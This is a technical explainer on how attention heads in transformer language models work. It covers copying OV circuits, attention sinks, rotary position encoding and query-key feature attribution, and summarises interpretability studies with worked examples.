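An OV table has billions of entries, too many for anyone to read, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a number that shows whether a head copies. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only scales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. For an OV table, an eigenvector is a weighted combination of tokens. If its eigenvalue is positive, attending to those tokens raises their own logits in the same proportions. For example, the combination might have positive entries for plural words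 and negative entries for singular ones, in which case attending to plural words raises the logits of plural words and lowers those of singular ones.

A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which agreed with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they read through the tables. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) still uses the test, in the form

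$$
\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}
$$

This ratio is 1 when all eigenvalues are positive and $-1$ when all are negative. Its numerator equals the sum of the table's diagonal, which is the total effect of tokens on their own logits. In a one-layer model with two heads, one head qualified as a copying head. Only half of the other head's eigenvalues were positive, and the rest had negative real parts.

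A perfect score does not guarantee that every token copies itself. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV table

$$
\begin{pmatrix}
4 & -3\\
2 & -1
\end{pmatrix}
$$

in which each column lists the effects of attending to one token. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so it scores 1. But attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues mention such cases and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying on average. A recent measurement gives an idea of how loose that average can be. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines a head that continues repeated text, in a model that fills in masked tokens. On a random sample of 26 tokens, attending to a token tended to raise that token's logit. Over the whole vocabulary, the copied token came out on top for only about one in five.

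*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) warns that a head's output can decode as copying without causing the behaviour it seems to explain. One of its tests replaces only the value that a head reads at a name's first mention with the value from a prompt that has a different name there. The head's attention weights stay the same, so any effect comes from what the head passes on.

Heads can also copy features of words rather than whole words. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms. These heads pass on grammatical information through the OV matrix, which the popular account describes as carrying meaning.

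### Skip-trigram bugs

A head determines which token to attend to independently of what it passes on from that token, so it cannot learn every pattern of three tokens. Suppose a one-layer model should predict "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", and one head handles both. The head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" with an attention weight of 0.8. Full attention to "keep" would add 3 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay", so the head adds 2.4 to both logits after either preposition. It therefore also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

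No other choice of numbers for this head would help, because the attending word can scale the whole contribution of "keep" but cannot change the proportions between "mind" and "bay". Elhage and colleagues call these unwanted combinations bugs and found them often, but did not measure how much the bugs harmed the model's performance. Two heads could avoid the problem if one attended to "keep" from "in" and promoted "mind", and the other attended to "keep" from "at" and promoted "bay".

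The restriction on a single head also holds in deeper models. "Keep" comes before "in" or "at", so under a causal mask its value cannot depend on which one follows. But deeper models also have feedforward layers, which can combine the information from "keep" with the current word after the head passes it on. Elhage and colleagues expected something like this to hide part of the problem in larger models.

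### High attention weights that move almost nothing

A head's output at "chase" depends on both the attention weights and the lengths of the values. If one token gets 95 percent of the attention and has a value of length 0.1, its contribution has length 0.095. Another token with 5 percent of the attention and a value of length 10 contributes 0.5, about five times as much. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) states that, in general, the length of the weighted sum is at most the sum of the values' lengths, each multiplied by its attention weight. A head that attends mainly to tokens with tiny values leaves the residual stream nearly unchanged.

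*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this happens in BERT-base. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives large attention weights to [SEP], a token that marks the end of a passage, and that changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. They measured that vector after the output projection, which is safer because the length of the value itself depends on the arbitrary matrix $B$.

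On 992 passages from Wikipedia, [SEP] contributed little despite its large attention weights. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors, which reduces their contribution. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, whereas its attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06). The value and output projections therefore help determine how much a word contributes, even though the query and key projections set its attention weight.

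For most tokens, attention weights are still a fair guide to what a head passes on, because the length of the vector typically varied by only about 22 percent around its mean within a head.

### Attention sinks

The worked example shows why tokens with small values would help a model. At "cats", the head spreads its attention evenly over the three words, so "cats" receives $(0.33, 0.33)$. $W_O$ then adds to the vector for "cats" the information that it has a subject, partly canine and partly feline. This information is noise, because no key matched the query.

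Trained models avoid much of this noise by giving heads a harmless place to attend. This is usually the first token, often a special marker for the start of the text, because every later position can attend to it. Researchers call a token that draws attention in this way an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. Of the tokens plotted, the apostrophe had the largest value and the start marker the smallest, so the head writes a lot after an apostrophe and very little otherwise.

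Sinks are common in large models. Barbero and colleagues found that 46 percent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B gave the first token more than 80 percent of their attention on average, as did 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels. Sinks took 60 percent of the attention, under a broad definition that includes the first 64 positions and any token with more than 5 percent of a passage's attention. Even so, the median head put at least 90 percent of its attention on sinks for only 3.8 percent of tokens. In that model, most heads with a strong sink still pass on something from other tokens most of the time.

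A sink token needs a key that many queries match and a value close to zero, both computed from the same vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how such a vector arises. Early layers, mainly through their feedforward part, give the token's vector a few enormous entries. Most current models rescale each vector to a standard length before the projections, which makes the sink token's other entries very small. Its rescaled vector is therefore nearly the same in every text, so the model can learn a $W_K$ that maps it to a key many queries match and a $W_V$ that maps it to almost zero.

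Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, tested whether the small value is a response to the softmax. Wang trained pairs of models that differed only in whether each head had a built-in way to abstain. This was an extra learned term in the softmax denominator, which takes a share of the attention and delivers nothing:

$$
a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}
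$$

The table compares the length of the first token's value with the average length for tokens from the fifth position on.

| Model size | Relative length, ordinary softmax | Relative length, extra term | Attention on first token, ordinary | Attention on first token, extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 0.42 | 0.99 | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| 350 million parameters | 0.36 | 1.01 | 11% | 0.7% |

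With the extra term, the first token's value vector had an ordinary length and the sink almost disappeared. The term took 53 percent of the attention in the larger model, and it takes 34 to 48 percent in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with the same mechanism. The 350-million-parameter model without the term put far less than that on its first token, but it gave 46 percent of its attention to the quarter of tokens with the smallest value vectors, so unwanted attention could go to tokens other than the first.

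The extra term improved prediction only slightly, and at 350 million parameters the gain was within the variation between training runs. Ordinary models seem to work well enough with sinks. Barbero and colleagues suggest that sinks may be necessary in models trained on long texts, because they stop information from different tokens from blending together. When they trained a small model with the start marker always first and then removed the marker, its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. This shows that the model had come to rely on its sink, but it doesn't show that every model needs one. Sun and colleagues could suppress sinks without making language modelling worse, and Wang's models did without them once they had another way to abstain.

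A head with a strong sink is not always idle. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of sink in DINOv2, a transformer for images, that look the same in the attention weights. In the first kind, found mostly in early and middle layers, the sink's value was less than a fifth of the normal length. In the second, found mostly in deeper layers, the value had a normal length, and the head added nearly the same vector to every position that attended to the sink. Setting the value to zero made little difference for the first kind but altered the model's final vectors for the second.

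It is therefore better to identify idle heads by measuring their outputs. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 measures of inactivity on 14 language models. For each input, they set the outputs of the heads selected by a measure to zero. On average, they could switch off more than 12 percent of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, within 1 percent of the original. The most reliable measure was the average length of a head's output vectors. Looking only for attention to the first token missed more than 7 percent of inactive heads.

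### Heads that copy meaning and heads that copy form

The OV matrix selects which aspect of a word a head passes on. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a word's meaning and heads that copy its spelling. They used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The model read random tokens, then such a word, then the same random tokens again. At the point where the word was due to start a second time, they took each head's output and inserted it into a run with a different first half. If this raised the probability of "ax", the token after next, the head was probably carrying the whole word. They called these concept heads. To find token heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and checked whether a head's output raised the probability of the next one.

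The highest-scoring concept heads and token heads were mostly different heads. Feucht and colleagues disabled each kind separately in Llama-2-7b by replacing the heads' outputs with averages. Without the concept heads, the model got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without the token heads, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. It could copy lists of English words in either condition, since either meaning or form is enough for that. With 32 token heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated, turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines". Two other models gave similar results, but the effect of disabling token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

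The concept heads' outputs seem to be independent of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads while the model was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a run that was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of a different set of heads, which researchers had identified by their role in signalling the task, changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. The OV matrix can thus pass on a word's meaning, its spelling or the relation that the answer should have to the word.

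These experiments do not isolate the effect of the OV matrix, because concept heads and token heads also attend to different positions. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", token heads attend to the word's first token and concept heads attend to its last, where earlier layers have gathered information about the whole word. The two kinds of head therefore apply their OV matrices to different vectors.

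Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, applied the OV matrices of concept heads and token heads to the same vectors. They added up the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b and multiplied the residual stream vectors of single words by the sum. They then tested analogies familiar from older word embeddings, such as whether Athens − Greece + China is nearest to Beijing. Accuracy was 80 percent, compared with 47 percent for the unmodified residual stream vectors. The matrices of the token heads did better on changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Analogies with plural nouns worked with both sets of matrices, but those with the verb ending "-s", which has more to do with agreement than meaning, worked only with the token heads.

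The sum of 80 OV matrices has full rank, so in principle it could keep all 4,096 dimensions of the stream. But accuracy held up when Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest directions, which suggests that the relevant information lies in a fairly small subspace. Searching for the nearest neighbour only among the words used in that task, not the whole vocabulary, also made the test easier. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, the selected heads did no better than the sum of all heads in the model. The model may not do this arithmetic itself, since the researchers applied matrices from many layers to vectors from one. The experiment still establishes that the same vector for a word contains both its meaning and its form, and that the OV matrices of different heads extract one or the other.

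## Word order and distance in the query-key match

The QK matrix gives two vectors the same score wherever their tokens appear in the text. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same three embeddings. Without a causal mask or any information about position, a head at "chase" computes the same scores, weights and weighted sum for both sentences. The feedforward layers work on each position separately, so "chase" ends up with the same vector in both sentences, however many layers the model has.

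A causal mask restores some information about word order, as *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) notes. "Chase" can draw on "dogs" in the first sentence and on "cats" in the second, so the worked example did not need positions. But if a full stop follows each sentence, a first-layer head at the full stop can draw on all three words in both cases, and its output is the same. Only later layers can distinguish the sentences there, because the mask let "chase" draw on a different noun in each.

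Without position encoding, a first-layer attention head cannot reliably attend to the previous token when words repeat. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, using a start marker followed by the same token twice. At the third position, the head must score the two copies equally, so neither can get more than half the attention. The proof applies only to a single head, and several layers together could in principle work out positions from the causal mask.

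### Adding position to the embedding

The original transformer adds a vector $p_i$ to the embedding at position $i$, and GPT-2 and BERT do the same with learned vectors. Writing $M$ for the QK matrix, the score in the first layer is then

$$
(x_i + p_i)^T M (x_j + p_j) = x_i^T M x_j + x_i^T M p_j + p_i^T M x_j + p_i^T M p_j
$$

The first term compares the two words and the last compares their positions. The middle terms compare one token's word with the other's position, so a head could make verbs attend to the token at position 1. The position vector also enters the value, which becomes $W_V x_j + W_V p_j$, so a head can pass on a token's position along with its identity. Because the sum $x_j + p_j$ goes into the residual stream, all three projections in later layers can use the position too, unless some layer cancels it.

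These vectors encode absolute positions. The formula does not make positions 4 and 5 relate to each other the way positions 104 and 105 do, so the model has to learn that from its training text.

### Rotary encoding

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many current language models use, adds nothing to the embedding. Instead, it turns each pair of entries in a query or key, like an arrow in a plane, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotation by an angle $\alpha$ is multiplication by

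$$
R(\alpha) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha\\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha \end{pmatrix}
$$

Let $q$ be one pair of entries from the query at position $i$, $k$ the matching pair from the key at position $j$, and $\theta$ the rotation speed, or frequency, in radians per token. The pair contributes

$$
\big(R(i\theta)\,q\big) \cdot \big(R(j\theta)\,k\big) = q^T R(i\theta)^T R(j\theta)\, k = q^T R\big((j-i)\theta\big)\, k
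$$

to the score. The last step holds because the transpose of a rotation is the same rotation backwards. Turning back by $i\theta$ and forward by $j\theta$ leaves a turn of $(j-i)\theta$, so the positions matter only through their difference. If $\Delta = i - j$ is the distance back to the attended token and $\varphi$ is the angle from $q$ to $k$ before any rotation, the contribution is

$$
\|q\|\,\|k\| \cos(\varphi - \Delta\theta)
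$$

The head adds up these contributions (64 of them for a head dimension of 128) and divides the sum by $\sqrt{d_k}$ as usual. In the standard version, pair $r$ rotates by $10000^{-2(r-1)/d_k}$ radians per token, from 1 radian (57 degrees) for the first pair down to roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian for the last. In effect, the head has a separate QK matrix for every distance, with a rotation between $W_Q^T$ and $W_K$. At distance 0 there is no rotation, so this is the ordinary QK matrix.

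Because the values stay unrotated, distance affects how much a token contributes to a head's output but not what it contributes. *RoVE* (2026) describes the value side as "position-blind" and tests a variant in which values also depend on relative position. Even in a standard model, a value can carry information about position if earlier layers have written it to the residual stream. Still, RoPE builds into the architecture one difference between the projections, which concerns distance, but it does not determine which projection encodes grammar or meaning.

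### A fast pair and a slow pair

Suppose $q$ and $k$ point the same way and each has length 2, so the contribution is $4\cos(\Delta\theta)$. The table lists this contribution for a fast and a slow pair, without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

| Speed (radians per token) | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.16 | −3.36 |
| 0.01 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.98 |

Suppose two tokens have identical keys, one at distance 1 and the other at distance 10. A head that used only the slow pair would give the nearer token 1.02 times the weight of the other, while a head that used only the fast pair would give it about 250 times the weight.

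The fast pair completes a turn every 6.3 tokens, so its contribution rises and falls repeatedly as distance grows. At distance 6 it contributes 3.84, more than at distance 1. A head therefore needs pairs of several speeds to single out one distance. The slow pair's contribution also changes with distance, but more gradually, and falls to −4 by distance 314.

People often justify RoPE by saying that it makes scores decline with distance. Barbero and colleagues object that this holds for queries and keys that already point the same way, but not in general. They show that independent random queries and keys have an average score of zero at every distance. They also construct, for any query and any distance, a key whose score is highest at that distance. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) points out that the zero average depends on the vectors being random, and analyses the queries and keys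 of trained models instead.

A head can prefer distance 1 by turning every key one step ahead of the query, so that $\varphi = \theta$. The fast pair then contributes 4 at distance 1, 2.16 at distances 0 and 2, and −3.64 at distance 10. This finds the previous token, but it would not find a verb's subject. In "the dogs near the cats bark", the subject of "bark" is "dogs", which is four tokens earlier, and the previous token is "cats".

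### Positional heads and the fast pairs

Barbero and colleagues examined how Gemma 7B, a Google model with 128 pairs per head, uses the different speeds. They measured the average length of each pair in the queries and keys on ten quotations from Shakespeare. The product of the two lengths is the most a pair can contribute to a score. In every layer the slow pairs were the longest on average, and the fast pairs were noticeably long mainly in the first and last layers. Slow pairs also tended to be longer in Llama 3.1 8B. The values had no such pattern in either model.

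A pair's length sets only an upper limit on its influence. If a slowly rotating pair has the same large entries in every key, it adds nearly the same amount to all of a query's scores, so it barely changes the attention weights after the softmax.

Two of the 16 heads in the first layer were exceptions to the general pattern, with unusually long fast pairs. One attended from each token to itself and the other to the previous token, apparently whatever the words were. Barbero and colleagues prove that RoPE allows a head to do this as sharply as one likes. If every token has the same query and the same key, with the key turned one step ahead for the previous-token version, all scores depend on distance alone, and lengthening the vectors pushes the weight on the chosen token towards one. Gemma's learned queries and keys closely resembled this construction.

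The construction requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to discard nearly everything that distinguishes one word from another. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that these matrices do so in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They examined the heads that gave, on average, at least 10 percent of their attention to the token at one fixed distance between 0 and 4. In these heads, a single direction accounted for more than 90 percent of the squared size of the queries, the keys or both. The residual stream vectors varied much more.

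This is partly because, at least in the first layer, the embeddings in Gemma and Llama all have a similar component along one direction, which the projections of these heads pick out. In Qwen, large learned constants added to the queries and keys have the same effect.

Cheng and colleagues also ran the heads on random tokens, and most heads still kept more than half of their attention on the usual distance. When they stopped the rotation of six of the 64 pairs, this attention fell the most if the six were fast-rotating pairs and the least if they were slow ones.

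These results support Barbero and colleagues' claim about the fast pairs, with evidence from more models and from an intervention. Cheng and colleagues describe both queries and keys as nearly identical across tokens, but their averages show only that at least one of the two is. *Chimera* (2026) reports the same split within a single previous-token head of Qwen3-4B, where the fast pairs select the position and content mainly affects the slow pairs.

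Position and content share the limited rank of the query-key match, so using pairs of entries for position leaves fewer for content. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) notes that if 32 of a head's 128 query and key entries serve position, at most 96 remain for matching content independently of distance.

### Content and the slow pairs

A slow pair gives nearly the same score at distance 1 and distance 10, so a head can use it to match words wherever they are. Barbero and colleagues suspected that Gemma's slow pairs carry meaning for this reason. They also proved that a head with only one rotating pair cannot keep finding a given token in arbitrarily long texts, because the pair eventually turns far enough to reverse which tokens score higher. With the standard value of 10,000 in the formula for the speeds, the slowest pair makes about two full turns over 128,000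 tokens, the context length of Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 uses 500,000 instead, which makes the pair turn more slowly.

If rotation only interferes with matching content, a model should do no worse when the slowest pairs don't rotate. Barbero and colleagues trained models with the Gemma 2B design from scratch on texts of up to 8,000 tokens and compared their perplexity on held-out text (lower is better). "Removing" a frequency here means its pair stays in the query and key but no longer rotates.

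| Rotation | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| No pairs | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| All pairs | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All except the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| All except the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Only the fastest quarter | 4.530 | 6.511 |

Leaving the slowest quarter of pairs unrotated improved results by about half a percent on Wiki and by almost nothing on FlanV2, a collection of instruction tasks. This is weak evidence about what the slow pairs do, because they turn by less than a tenth of a radian over 100 tokens and stopping them changes most scores very little. Stopping the fastest quarter also did little harm, and on Wiki the result was marginally better than with full rotation.

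Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, tested the slow pairs more directly. The models had to repeat a random five-character passphrase hidden in a long stretch of book text. Bayram identified retrieval heads, which attend from the answer's position back to the passphrase, and set some of their entries to zero. Zeroing the 32 slowest of 128 entries cut accuracy from 100 to 18 percent, while zeroing 32 random entries cut it only to 98 percent. The same change to other heads in the same layers had no effect.

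The direction of the result was the same in five models from four families, and it confirms an earlier finding by Chiang and Yogatama. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) applies the idea to choose which distant tokens a retrieval head should read, scoring them on the slow part of the queries and keys. These experiments show that retrieval depends on slow pairs, but not that the pairs represent word meaning, since a random passphrase has no meaning.

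Gemma 7B's apostrophe head does not fit a simple split between position and meaning. Barbero and colleagues found that it uses fast pairs to detect an apostrophe one token back. They believe a slow pair keeps the head's attention on the start marker the rest of the time. If so, the slow pair serves an attention sink, which has to work from any distance.

### Very large entries in queries and keys

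In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured the size of every query entry in each head over a whole text, and called an entry massive if it was more than five times the head's average. They did the same for keys and values. In Llama, Gemma, Qwen and other models with RoPE, massive entries appeared in queries and keys from the first layer on, mostly in the slowly rotating pairs and at similar places in different heads. The values had no such pattern.

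They then replaced the massive entries with an average while the model read the prompt, and left the model alone while it wrote its answer. As a control, they replaced other entries. These are the accuracies for Llama3-8B, in percent:

| Task | Unchanged | Other entries replaced | Massive entries replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.9 | 77.4 | 4.0 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 95.4 | 95.4 | 11.0 |
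| Finding a short passkey in the prompt | 100 | 100 | 9.0 |
| Facts about cities | 99.4 | 99.4 | 88.2 |
| Facts about sports | 95.0 | 94.5 | 74.5 |
| Facts about art | 93.5 | 93.0 | 64.0 |

Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. Jin and colleagues conclude that the massive entries matter much more for using information in the prompt than for recalling facts learned during training.

A further test supports the researchers' explanation. They told the models that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom and asked whether it was still in the United States. Unchanged Llama and Qwen models answered about half of such questions correctly. They did clearly better when the massive entries were replaced, as one would expect if they no longer took in the false statement.

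The contrast is probably less clean than it looks in the table. Guessing would get about half of the film reviews right, so a score of 11 percent means the model mostly wasn't giving usable answers. On the same task, its perplexity rose to about 80 and its output became highly repetitive. The intervention may have damaged its ability to write coherent text, which matters more in a long mathematical solution than in a one-word answer about a city. Recall also fell, by almost 30 points for art. The control was also mild, because Jin and colleagues describe it as replacing the smallest entries. Bayram's random entries make a fairer comparison.

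Later work also complicates the claim that RoPE causes the concentration. Jin and colleagues found no massive entries in GPT-2, OPT or other models without RoPE. But *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026) measured how much each query and key dimension contributes to the scores in GPT-2 Medium, and found that a minority of dimensions dominate there too. The contribution is spread over more dimensions than in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which uses RoPE. The two studies used different measures, so both findings can be right. RoPE may strengthen a concentration that arises without it, and may determine which entries the concentration falls on.

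*Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the large entries in slow pairs to features that help attention sinks attract attention from every position, so the entries need not carry content. Replacing these entries could disturb the sinks throughout the model, which might explain some of the damage that Jin and colleagues attribute to lost context.

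## Splitting an attention score into matching features

Every entry of the vectors in the invented model has a meaning, so the QK matrix shows why "chase" gives "dogs" a score of 4. A score in a trained model comes from thousands of entries that mean little individually. To find out which properties of two words a head has matched, researchers rewrite the score as a sum of terms, each pairing one property of the attending token with one property of the other token. The properties can come from a sparse autoencoder, from a comparison of chosen examples or from the QK matrix itself.

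### Feature pairs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders and call their method QK attribution. An autoencoder approximates the vectors of the attending token $x$ and the other token $y$ as sums of features:

$$
x = \sum_a z_a f_a + b + e_x, \qquad y = \sum_c w_c f_c + b + e_y
$$

The $f$ are feature directions, and $z_a$ and $w_c$ are their strengths in the two tokens. The vector $b$ is a constant that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction, and $e_x$ and $e_y$ are the parts it fails to reconstruct. Putting both sums into $x^T M y$, where $M$ is the QK matrix, and multiplying out gives

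$$
x^T M y = \sum_{a,c} z_a w_c\,(f_a^T M f_c) + \sum_a z_a\, f_a^T M b + \sum_c w_c\, b^T M f_c + b^T M b + \text{terms with } e_x \text{ or } e_y
$$

The split is exact because the score is linear in each vector. When "chase" attends to "dogs", the verb–noun pair contributes the whole score of 4 and the verb–canine pair contributes 0.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same expansion without the error terms. It points out that the number $f_a^T M f_c$ depends only on the model's weights. One can compute it for any two features before the model processes any text, and the text then determines how strongly each feature is present. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also writes scores as sums over pairs, but it splits the weight matrices instead of the vectors.

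A term that pairs a feature of the attending token with $b$ on the other side is the same for every token the head could attend to, so it cancels in the softmax (if we ignore the rescaling of vectors before the projections). A term that pairs $b$ on the attending side with a feature of the other token biases the head toward tokens with that feature, whatever the attending token is.

With 300 active features in each token, a single score has 90,000 feature pairs, so researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest. They also need to know which heads to look at. Kamath and colleagues start from a feature $s$ at one position that influences a feature $t$ at another position in the next layer, and calculate how much of this influence passes through each head:

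$$
a_{ij}\; z_s z_t\; f_t^T W_O W_V f_s
$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight between the two positions. The team's earlier diagrams of influence between features held the attention weights fixed, so they didn't show why a head attended where it did. QK attribution adds that explanation for the most important heads.

### Three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt is the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", which the model completes with "grand" ("big"). Features for "small" influence features for "large" through a limited group of heads, whose scores depend partly on "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to output "grand" and began to predict "petit" ("small")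 and words with similar meanings, such as "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

Since the influence from "small" to "large" passes through these heads, their OV matrices must convert "small" into "large". The query helps determine when they do so, because it carries the information that an opposite is needed.

Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answers "B". Earlier analysis had traced the answer to the letter "B" in the list of options, but could not explain why the model used that letter and not "A" or "C". QK attribution shows that the heads involved match a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. Part of the score comes from the constant $b$ on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers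 in any context. Query features that signal a multiple-choice question strengthen this tendency.

Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features in the keys of option B. In two of the tests, they also added these features to the keys of option A or option C. The model's answer changed as their explanation predicts. They had less success explaining how the model recognises 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features draw on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for the question, but reconstruction errors hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

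For the third case, the researchers gave the model the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answers yes, but answers no if "red" replaces "yellow". Two groups of heads attend from the colour word back to "banana". In what the researchers call concordance heads, the pair banana–yellow raises the attention score and banana–red lowers it. In discordance heads, the effects are reversed. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

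Many of the features these heads read at "banana" are general noun features. They vary somewhat between the two prompts, but the variation doesn't explain the different answers. The OV matrices of the concordance heads turn these features into a feature for plausible properties, while those of the discordance heads produce a feature for discordant statements. Later layers turn these outputs into "Yes" or "No".

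To test this explanation, the researchers added a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one in the query-side input to both groups of heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling the output of one head from either group could also reverse the answer. Changing "no" to "yes" through concordance heads took a larger intervention than changing "yes" to "no" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one conflict is enough to reject it.

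The same heads respond to arithmetic. When the prompt asks whether 18+5=23, the token "23" has features for numbers that are five apart. These features match "5" in the concordance heads. If the prompt has "6" in place of "5", the features raise the scores of the discordance heads.

A simpler check of the two groups needs no autoencoder. If $v$ is an eigenvector of the QK matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

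$$
v^T M v = \lambda \|v\|^2
$$

so two tokens that both contain $v$ score higher when $\lambda$ is positive and lower when it is negative. The eigenvalues were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads.

The banana case is hard to reconcile with the popular account of the projections. The fact that bananas are yellow affects the answer through the query-key match, and the values do little to distinguish the true statement from the false one. Earlier layers may have added colour information to the vector for "banana" before the match, so the QK matrix doesn't have to store the fact by itself.

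### Missing features and competing tokens

QK attribution explains a score only as well as the features reconstruct the two vectors, and errors on both sides compound. If the features reproduce 80 percent of what a rank-1 head reads from each token, feature pairs account for $0.8 \times 0.8$, or 64 percent, of the score. The other 36 percent comes from terms that involve at least one reconstruction error, which has no label.

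The result also depends on which features the autoencoder has learned. It is trained to reconstruct the whole vector, although a head compares only a small part of it. Wynrow and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to learn features suited to the match itself, using a learned mask that keeps few feature pairs. Kamath and colleagues instead trained an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, which let them attribute each influence to single heads and avoid tracing long chains of them. With this approach, however, influences through the feedforward layers are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt in question.

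A large term does not explain why a head attended to a token if the term is equally large for every other visible token. A head may also attend to one token mainly because negative terms lower the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, including the negative ones, but they must search for the important inhibitory effects by hand.

### Comparing matching and non-matching pairs

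Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do without an autoencoder. They choose a property and compare pairs of tokens that match on it with pairs that do not. For each pair they form the matrix $q k^T$ from the query and the key. They average these matrices separately over the matching pairs ($C^+$) and the non-matching pairs ($C^-$), and subtract:

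$$
\Delta C = C^+ - C^-
$$

A small example shows why the subtraction isolates a property. Suppose queries and keys have two entries, one for size and one for colour, each either 1 or −1 and independent of the other. We want to find the size component, so colour is the same within each pair, whether or not size matches. The averages are

$$
C^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
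C^- = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The contribution of colour is the same in both averages and cancels. In a trained head, size would not have an entry to itself, so Lee and colleagues use singular value decomposition to find the relevant directions. This writes any matrix as a sum

$$
\Delta C = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \cdots
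$$

in which the $u$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, as are the $v$, and the singular values $\sigma$ are positive and decrease. Here each $u$ is a direction in the queries and each $v$ the matching direction in the keys. The example has only one term, with $\sigma_1 = 2$ and both directions equal to $(1,0)$. For real matrices, which always contain some noise, Lee and colleagues count the terms needed to reach 99 percent of the matrix's squared size.

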